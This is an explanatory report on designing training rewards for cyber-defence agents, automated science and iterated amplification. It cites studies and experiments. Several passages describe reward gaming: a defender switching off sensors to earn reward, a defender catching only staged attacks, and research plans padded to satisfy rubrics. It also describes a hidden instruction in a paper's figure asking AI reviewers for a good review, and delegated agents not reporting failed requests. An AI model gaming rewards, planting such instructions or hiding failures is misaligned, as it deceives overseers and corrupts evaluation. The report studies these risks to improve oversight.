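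Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found another way the reward can miss intrusions. Simulators usually calculate the reward at the end of each step, so it leaves out any machine that the attacker takes over and the defender restores within the same step. They therefore counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step, and used the higher count to compare defenders trained with different rewards.

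Some of these rewards were dense, with penalties for many situations, while others were sparse and gave points in only one or two. The researchers trained 25 defenders for each reward and setting in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge. The table shows the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better.

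| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: a point for a clean network | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse: a penalty only for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Sparse: both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Dense: a penalty for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Dense: the more complex kind in common use | 6.21 | 1.41 |

The penalty for the worst outcome did badly because that outcome becomes rarer as the defender improves, which leaves less to learn from. Rewarding a clean network avoids this problem because a better defender earns the reward more often.

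The advantage of sparse rewards is clear in Yawning Titan but much less so in MiniCAGE. In the worst 5 percent of MiniCAGE cases, defenders trained with a sparse reward for keeping the network clean had 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for those trained on the standard reward. The sparse reward also led to more attacks that disrupted the operational server, 0.28 per episode compared with 0.03. But attackers gained high-level access to operational machines only 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12 under the standard reward. Which defender is better depends on how much worse it is to lose the server than to have an intruder close to it.

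An earlier study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), includes cases where the dense reward worked better. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, the network could be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10 percent of the time. The sparse reward's point for a clean network was so rare that the dense reward produced better defenders on networks of 10 or more machines. With decoys, the sparse reward gave perfect results on networks of up to 20 machines.

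Giving a defender a point for a clean network is a good reward when a program can check that the network is clean, as in a simulator. On a real network, a company could only reward each day without an alarm, and a defender that switched off every sensor would earn the maximum. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the information their score requires is unavailable on real networks, and they recommend using the score to design rewards and evaluate defenders in training.

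### From simulators to real networks

A defender trained in a simulator is useful only if its skill carries over to real networks. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write that they know of no defender in real use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. They also found that scores in the fourth CAGE challenge are hard to interpret even within the simulator.

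The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a machine restored, a penalty that the published reward tables don't list. It applies even if the simulator discards the order because the defender is still busy with its previous action. These penalties accounted for 41.4 percent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two baseline defenders, and for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between KEEP and the other baseline. Two runs of the same defender also differed by up to 14.9 points by chance, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. A gap between two scores may therefore reflect restore penalties or chance rather than a difference in security.

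*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) notes that most earlier work does not test defenders outside the simulator, and *The MAL Simulator* (2026) calls such a test a major piece of work without much precedent. The usual step between a simulator and a live network is an emulated network, which runs real software on real or virtual machines but has no real users or attackers. In the original CybORG report, as cited in *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), agents trained in simulation succeeded only 66 percent of the time on the matching emulated network.

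Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender on an emulated network of eight machines. The defender received alerts every five seconds but could not directly see whether a machine was compromised. Its reward could use the attacker's actual progress because the researchers ran the attacker. After three days of training, the defender lost about half as many points as two standard methods given the same computing power. Each episode took roughly eight minutes, so three days allowed only about 520 episodes, run one after another. The defender made up for this by learning a model of the network and practising in it. It faced only two scripted attackers, neither of which adapted to its behaviour.

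*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that training on a live network, with real users and attackers, would remove the gap between the simulated and the real network. It would also remove the ground truth needed to compute the reward. The paper stresses the need to simulate ordinary users as well as attackers, because a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks by blocking everyone's traffic.

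### Staging attacks to measure what sensors miss

An organisation can stage attacks on its own live network so that it has some known attacks to check its defenders against. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar method in software development, where a company deliberately adds flaws to a program and measures what share its testers find. A security team could run 50 harmless attacks without warning the defenders. If the defenders notice 30, their detection rate is about 60 percent. If they also detect six real intrusions in the same period, the team can estimate that about ten occurred.

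With only 50 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 46 to 74 percent, so six detections could mean 8 to 13 real intrusions. A larger error arises if the tests are easier to detect than real intrusions. If only 30 percent of real intrusions are detected, six detections mean 20 intrusions. Tests should therefore imitate slow, quiet intrusions as well as common ones, and cover devices with little monitoring.

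Staged attacks would have exposed the weakened sensors at once, because the share detected would have fallen from 60 to 30 percent. They are therefore a good basis for a reward, as long as the defender cannot tell them from real intrusions. If it can, training will favour a defender that catches only staged attacks. Varying the staged attacks and keeping some kinds out of training would help reveal this problem.

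### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture–recapture estimates what was missed without staging anything. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula and notes that people have also used it to count faults in software. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ items, with n₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

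N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂.

Suppose two teams search the same network independently. One finds 40 intrusions, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all intrusions, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different intrusions, so they missed about 42. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap. With 9 intrusions in common it would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80.

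The teams must not share findings, and neither may remove what it finds until the other has finished looking. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a version for software in which one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws in place for a second team to find. Leaving a live intruder in place would be reckless, so a company would do better to give both teams copies of the same records.

But then both teams will miss any intrusion that the records leave out. Suppose there are another 50 intrusions on devices that keep no logs. The teams still find 40 and 30 with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 150 and together they missed 92. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains that nobody can observe the group that every search missed, and that the assumption that the searches are independent is often doubtful.

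The estimate is also too low when the same intrusions are merely hard for both teams to find. Suppose that 50 of 100 intrusions are easy to find and 50 are hard. The first team finds 70 percent of the easy ones and the second finds 50 percent, while each finds 10 percent of the hard ones. They again find 40 and 30, but now they have about 18 in common, because both lists consist mainly of easy cases. The formula gives 67 intrusions instead of 100, which would mean that the teams missed 15 rather than 48.

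When teams specialise in different kinds of intrusion, their lists overlap less than chance would predict, so the estimate is too high instead of too low. Shared blind spots are the greater worry because they make a defence look safer than it is, and they are likely when both teams use the same tools or training. A reward based on the estimate could make this problem worse, because two teams that learn to report the same cases will appear to have missed almost nothing.

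Staged attacks can test for this problem. If an organisation stages 50 attacks and the teams find 25 and 20 of them, with 16 in common, the formula gives 31 instead of 50. The shortfall shows that the teams share blind spots, and the staged attacks they both missed reveal some of them. The test won't reveal blind spots that the people staging the attacks also share.

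## Science: rewarding research before its value is known

The value of a piece of research usually becomes clear when other people build on it or find that they can't. This can take decades, but a system in training needs its reward much sooner.

A reward for research might track whether a result is correct, new or important, but a result can easily have one of these qualities without the others. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had only found published solutions, which the owner of a website about the problems had missed. They were useful but not new. A result that seems important may also be incorrect. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts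 learning* reports that a paper on how ChatGPT helps students learn drew hundreds of citations, but its publisher retracted it over doubts about the findings.

Each quality has its own source of feedback and its own delay. The entries below are rough.

| Is the result... | What can check it | How late | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct? | A proof checker, an experiment or a repeat of the study | Seconds to years | Whether the thing checked was the thing intended |
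| new? | A search of the literature, or a specialist | Hours to months | Earlier work under another name |
| important? | Whether other people use it | Years to decades | Ideas that nobody is ready to use yet |

### Work that a program or an experiment can score

Correctness is easiest to reward when a program can test the result. In AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program scores each version, and the search continues from the versions that do well. Its reported results include improvements on mathematical and computing tasks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). If the goal were a faster sorting method, the scoring program would time each run and check that the list came out in order. AlphaEvolve uses its scores to guide a search, but they could also be used as rewards in training. The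 scores don't have to measure importance, because people judged that when they chose the goal.

Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This gives a reward of 1 or 0, but only for the statement as written in Lean. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version mistakenly has "some even number above 2", then 4 = 2 + 2 proves it and Lean will accept the proof. So a person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

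A laboratory could provide rewards in a similar way. A model would propose chemical compounds, a robot would make and test them, and the measured results would become the rewards. But training can require a very large number of tests. The AppWorld training described earlier used 259,200 attempts, which would take about seven years at 100 experiments a day. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) add in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that trial and error in the real world can waste resources and raise ethical problems, especially early in training, when many plans are bad. They consider accurate simulators infeasible in fields such as medicine. The measurement may also be a proxy, as when a compound kills bacteria in a dish but does not help a patient.

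### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company also released Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

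Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. A formal check should catch a wrong sign, but a reader may miss it, and training that rewards convincing manuscripts would have rewarded all three. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects more errors to turn up. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The company's much smaller August release was easier to trust. It contained ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

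Lean cannot check whether a result matters. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that it judged significant enough. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant. That is one person's opinion of a small sample, but it shows how far two judgements of importance can differ about the same proofs.

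One point for every accepted proof is therefore a good reward for a model that works on problems chosen by people, but it would be a bad reward for a model that chooses its own. If a minor statement takes two attempts on average to prove and an important one takes a thousand, the model would earn 500 times as many points per attempt by proving minor statements.

### Rewards from citations

Citations are the most widely available sign that researchers found a paper useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train a reward model called Scientific Judge. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they made 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had significantly more citations than the other. The model read both titles and abstracts and received a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper. In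 the tests, an answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed. The table gives the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter version.

| Which paper has the higher... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| citation count (papers through 2024) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| citation count (papers from 2025) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| review score at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
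| score for online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model did slightly better on the first test than GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6 percent. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when the papers in each pair were linked to the same academic or covered very similar topics, so the judge had learned more than which names and subjects are popular. Tong and colleagues take its success on review scores and online attention as evidence that it learned something general about scientific value, but a judge that had learned what attracts attention would also do well on both.

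They then used a smaller version of the judge to reward Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. It wrote a group of ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat:

reward = wins / (G − 1),

where G is the number of ideas in the group. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Comparing ideas within a group nearly always gives some of them higher rewards than others, so the model has something to learn from. But the average reward is always 0.5, and eight worthless ideas earn as much between them as eight brilliant ones.

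A panel of three strong language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to the untrained model's for 81.5 percent of papers. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was 73.0 percent, so citations account for only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The judge had also learned from the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results, whereas a proposed idea has no results yet.

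Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential later. Counting citations too early mislabels these papers, and waiting longer brings back the delay the method is meant to avoid. Citations are also becoming less reliable as evidence that anyone has read the cited work. In an audit included in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

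### Rubrics drawn from published papers

A citation count scores a whole paper with a single number. Goel and colleagues wanted a more detailed reward for research plans, so they had a language model extract a research goal and a rubric of ten features a good plan should have from each published paper in a collection. Their machine-learning set had 6,872 training goals, and they built other sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

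The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan with the rubric in front of it. It counted an item as satisfied only if that part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was

(items satisfied / total items) − penalty,

where the penalty was 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or broke the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfied seven items out of ten earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long. In early experiments without this limit, plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more items.

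Twenty-five experts compared plans that a model wrote before and after training. The plans covered 100 machine-learning goals, with three experts on each goal and 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Criterion | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to give better results | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
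| Feasible without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The plans became more thorough but also more complicated, partly because the grader kept raising its marks for efficiency, while a stronger model lowered them. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising but the stronger model's no longer kept pace, and the plans had begun to fill with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

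The reward doesn't measure novelty or value, which the researcher has to judge when setting the goal. It also favours the original paper's method. The experts considered 84 percent of the rubric items necessary, but a plan that reached the goal by a method the paper's authors had never thought of could still lose points. Nobody carried out the plans, so "better results" refers to what the experts expected.

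### Predicting which idea will work

An experiment can show which of two methods performs better, and the result can be used to train a model to predict such outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, together with the benchmarks on which the papers had compared them. They labelled the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict the winner, and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

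Accuracy rose from about 52 percent, barely better than guessing, to 77 percent. On 45 harder pairs about language models, the system got 64.4 percent right. Groups of five researchers, most of whom had published on the topic, got 48.9 percent by majority vote, which is no better than guessing. The system got only seven more pairs right than the researchers did.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible biases, such as a preference for complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3 percent when the winning idea had the suspected feature and 68.5 percent when it didn't. The system therefore relies somewhat on such features, but it still does much better than chance when the winning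 idea lacks them.

The most demanding test used unpublished ideas that researchers had since carried out, which took an average of 103 hours each. The system predicted 21 of 33 results correctly, or 63.6 percent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence. Wen and colleagues propose using the system as a reward model for generating ideas, but they did not train anything with it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same use for smaller models trained on results from public leaderboards, but also does not measure the effect on idea generation.

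A predictor of this kind can predict which method will score higher on a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark measures anything worth improving. Its main advantage over a citation judge is that a laboratory can run some of the experiments and find out within weeks whether the predictions are still accurate. This check matters once a model is trained against the predictor, because the model will start to propose ideas unlike those in the 6,000 pairs.

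### How reliable the experts are

Learned rewards are attractive partly because expert reviewers do not judge research reliably. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its reviewers by sending the same papers to two committees. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

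Both figures can be true because committees reject most papers. Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers. If 12 of their choices match, each has accepted 13 papers that the other rejected, so they disagree on 26. If they chose at random, they would both accept about 6 papers and disagree on about 38. Peer review is therefore clearly more consistent than a lottery, but well short of perfect agreement.

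About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging four scores cuts the subjective part to a quarter, so it falls from a half to a fifth of the total variation. More reviewers would help less with predictions like those in Wen and colleagues' study. Each researcher agreed with the majority of their group 75.1 percent of the time, not far above the roughly 69 percent expected from five people tossing coins.

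Averaging doesn't help when a whole field makes the same mistake, as physicists did about the aether. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists did not accept this until the 1960s. A reward model trained on geologists' reviews or citations in 1940 would have given his idea a low score.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the question unusually well, so they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors from each paper to review what the agents wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving unexpected kinds of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to additional computing power.

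The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. On a scale from 1 to 6, the researchers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had started from ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, so poor judgement seems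 a better explanation than dishonesty.

Automated reviews identified many of the same faults as the human experts. But they mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that reliably judged research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They add that because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether this reviewer could recognize good work or rejected everything. A reviewer that rejects everything would provide no training signal, and one that is easily fooled could be worse. Retraction Watch describes a published paper with a hidden instruction in a figure asking AI reviewers for a good review. Training a model against reviewers that can be fooled this way could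 teach it the same trick.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Their method produces unusually well-informed verdicts, but each one depends on months of earlier work by the reviewers and days of reviewing, so it is more practical as an occasional test than as a reward for thousands of attempts.

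### Where science corrects itself too late

Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, repeated testing eventually corrects scientists' errors of judgement, but they note that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise.

A reward learned from researchers' judgments reproduces what they believe at the time, including mistakes they will later correct. If a result fails to replicate five years after a model learned from it, the model may have produced five years of work based on the error. Designers can shorten this period by paying to replicate a random sample of results, correcting the labels of those that fail, and retraining the model. Replication is affordable in much of computer science. It is harder in psychology, where a single attempt may not settle the question, and harder still for treatments whose effects take decades to appear.

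Automated research can also produce results faster than people can check them. According to Infobae, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, was overwhelmed just going through the summaries of OpenAI's manuscripts, which ran to about 40 pages. The remaining mistakes may be unusually hard to find, because training for reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

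In some fields, finding out by experience is unsafe. The trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats corrected a mistaken belief by counting deaths. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about research on whether an AI system is safe to release. If the research is too optimistic, a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. They conclude that agents doing this work have to judge well the first time, and that training them on human approval won't teach them to, because people may approve of the same mistakes.

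## Splitting a task into parts that people can judge

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds a training signal for a large question from many smaller judgements that people can make. For example, a city councillor who can't say which of two transit designs is better may still notice that a cost estimate leaves out the tunnels. The method needs people who can split a question into useful parts and a model that can learn to answer those parts, but it doesn't need a simulator or an early measurement that predicts the true outcome.

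### How iterated amplification works

The method trains a model, X, with the help of a person, H. When H gets a question that is too hard, H thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help, asks a copy of X, and reads the reply. After several subquestions, H answers the original question. This combination of H and the copies of X is called Amplify^H(X). X then learns to give the combination's answers without help.

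One of the 2018 test tasks shows how this can take a model further than H could go alone. There are 64 numbered boxes, each containing a card with the number of the next box to go to. The question is where you end up if you start at box 12 and follow 32 cards. H can look up single cards, but only has the patience for two or three. At first X answers at random, so H can only teach it to follow two or three cards. Once X has learned that, H can follow four cards by asking X where the first two lead, and then where the next two lead from there. Once X can follow four to seven cards in one go, H can use it to follow eight, and after two more doublings they can follow 32, with H still only splitting questions in two and looking up the occasional card.

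X's target therefore changes as X learns. H working with copies of X answers slightly better than X alone, and X learns to match those answers. This also improves the copies that help H, so the combination gets better again. If all goes well, X ends up answering roughly as a huge team of people like H would. If each question were split into three subquestions, ten levels deep, the team would have more than 88,000 members. Because X is trained only on questions and final answers, it doesn't have to work the way the team would, and may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole.

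Asking a person to help with every training example would be expensive. A second model, H′, therefore learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines the replies. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
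4. X trains on the questions and answers that H′ and X have produced together.

H′ needs continual retraining, because X's replies change as X improves, and H responds differently to a sensible reply than to a random one.

OpenAI illustrated the method with network security. A person could split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into examining attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further splits might narrow the task to one server, then to one hour of its log, and finally to whether a particular line in the log is suspicious. The example assumes that a person can identify the parts of any piece of the task and can do the smallest pieces. Training starts with the smallest pieces and moves on to larger ones as the model learns.

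### From answers to rewards

In the 2018 experiments, X copied the combination's answers. Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to involve learning a reward function from the combination and training X to maximise it instead. For example, one model could propose transit designs, a person and several helpers could evaluate each design piece by piece, and a reward model could learn from their evaluations.

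Recursive reward modelling is a closely related proposal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on reward models that learn from a system's users. In the recursive version, the user judges the system's work with help from assistants that learned easier evaluation tasks in the same way. A planner might score whole designs with help from one assistant that checks passenger forecasts and another that checks cost estimates. The planner's scores would train a system that could itself assist with a harder evaluation.

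Recursive reward modelling and debate have had limited empirical testing so far, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026).

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy tasks. A hand-written program, the decomposer, took the place of H.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the decomposer |
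|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do 32 cards lead from box 12? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

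X learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed at most 24,000 examples of how to split a question for any one task. This is its main advantage if people have to provide each example. The method needed somewhat more training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X have to run several times to produce one answer, which takes about as long as training on that answer.

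The researchers say that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. Designers of a real system would also have to choose training questions that cover both the questions they care about and all the subquestions.

Unlike real tasks, the toy tasks also guaranteed that the decomposer received correct answers to the smallest questions, such as what is written on a single card, and had an exact rule for combining the replies. The experiments are good evidence that training can remain stable while its target changes, but they don't show that people's judgements of small parts combine into a sound judgement of a whole task.

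### Comparing two transit designs

The paper's main example of a real task is choosing between two designs for a transit system, where data on the results take ten years to arrive. A person could start with three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Usefulness splits into the needs each design serves, its capacity and likely use, and its speed and reliability. Estimating likely use splits again into measuring how many people travel now, correcting errors in the counts and extrapolating the trend. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, disruption and the interest on the debt.

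Suppose the helpers report that design A would carry 40,000 passengers a day and save each of them 6 minutes, while design B would carry 30,000 and save each of them 10. A then saves 4,000 hours a day and B saves 5,000. If A costs £2 billion and B costs £2.4 billion, A saves 2,000 hours a day per billion pounds and B saves about 2,080. B looks slightly better, but it would look slightly worse if its passenger forecast were 5 percent too high.

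Someone also has to decide whether hours saved per pound is the right measure, since A might serve a poorer district. In iterated amplification, H makes these value judgements when combining the replies, and X is supposed to learn them along with the facts.

Even after the split, one of the smaller questions is how many passengers each line will carry in ten years, and nobody can check the answer until then. But this question is narrower than the original, and past projects provide evidence about it, because planners can compare old forecasts with actual passenger numbers. Splitting a task helps most when it produces questions with this kind of evidence.

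### Four premises

The case for using the method on real tasks depends on four premises.

1. People can split the task into parts that are easier than the whole and cover what matters.
2. A person coordinating several copies of a model gives better answers than one copy does.
3. People judge the smallest parts soundly.
4. The answers to the parts combine into a correct answer to the whole.

If all four hold, H and X together keep giving better answers than X alone, so X can learn to answer questions that no single person could judge.

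### Splitting the right question

Xu and colleagues tested a version of this in which a model, GPT-5-mini, split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. If its confidence on a subtask was below 80 percent, it passed that subtask to people recruited online. It then combined all the answers. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of unassisted people.

| Type of question | Change in accuracy |
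|---|---|
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Factual questions that need a web search (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

These figures come from only the 122 questions the model was least confident about, spread across eight datasets, so a few answers could change any row considerably. On QuALITY, the model passed only 0.5 percent of the subtasks to people, so people's answers probably contributed little to the gain.

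The failure on deception is the most informative result. People had to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about deception. Even perfect answers to these subtasks would not have helped people decide. A person might have split the question better, so this result is stronger evidence against leaving the splitting to an unsupervised model than against iterated amplification itself.

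People can also struggle to split up tasks. Factored cognition is the idea that people can do difficult thinking in many small, separate pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists projects that explored this idea, including a relay in which people collaborated on programming puzzles. They left most of the puzzles unsolved, but they had little experience dividing up work this way, and nobody rigorously compared them with people working normally.

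### Whether a group beats one copy

Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than a team of people. The copies can work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Human organisations often do much better than individuals despite such difficulties. Training can also work when the collaboration is very inefficient, because the model has something to learn even if ten copies together do only slightly better than one.

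Early language models did much better when they worked in steps. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66 percent right when it worked through the steps and 15 percent when it answered immediately. With three levels, those figures fell to 17 percent and 2 percent.

More recent models can work through the steps on their own, so dividing the work among copies helps less. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave four models lists of independent facts to find, such as the publication years of five books. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web for each fact in turn. In another, a coordinator without web access had to delegate each fact to a fresh copy of the same model, which could search the web and sent back only its final answer. Delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of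 32 comparisons, better in 10 and equally well in one.

| | Single agent | Forced delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from before the model's training data ended | 77% | 77% |
| More recent facts | 75% | 66% |

Much of the loss occurred when information passed between copies. One coordinator needed the publication year of the book *The Calamity Club*, but mistook it for a film and sent a copy to look for that. In another case, a website blocked the copy's request and the copy did not report this, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed in the same way. Telling copies to report such failures helped only a little.

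One agent could handle these easy questions in a single session, so the results don't rule out gains on tasks too large for that. They do show that splitting has a drawback even when the parts are completely independent. Anyone who plans to train on signals from a group of copies should first check, on questions with known answers, that the group beats a single copy with the same tools.

### Judging the small parts

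Ought (2020) tested the third premise directly with people. It asked experts to read a film review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, whether or not the claim was true. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

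The experiment collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. When arguments had two levels of evidence, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 91 percent. Its overall accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim.

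These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the pass mark after seeing the data. In effect, a step passed if every judge gave it a probability of about 23 percent or more. When the researchers required a median probability of at least 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results were sensitive to how the researchers combined the judgements.

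Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge could reasonably take them for teenagers. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. A line in a log file can mislead in the same way. A successful login at 3 a.m. looks harmless unless the judge knows that the employee is on holiday, and the evidence for that may be in records the judge never sees.

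More recent evidence suggests that people also defer to the model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three raters with and without help on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks, explained why each one mattered and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could change these answers and completed the remaining subtasks themselves.

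| | Without help | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on questions the model got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The model alone got about 366 in every 1,000 questions wrong. Raters without help answered about 132 of those correctly, but raters with subtasks answered only about 80 correctly. Overall accuracy still rose because raters agreed more often with the model when it was right. On one dataset, the model had filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of adding their own. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the change.

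A reward built from the assisted judgements would therefore have been slightly more accurate on average but worse at correcting the model's mistakes, which is what the human judgements are for. Designers should measure accuracy separately on questions the model gets wrong. They could also try asking people for their own answers before showing them the model's.

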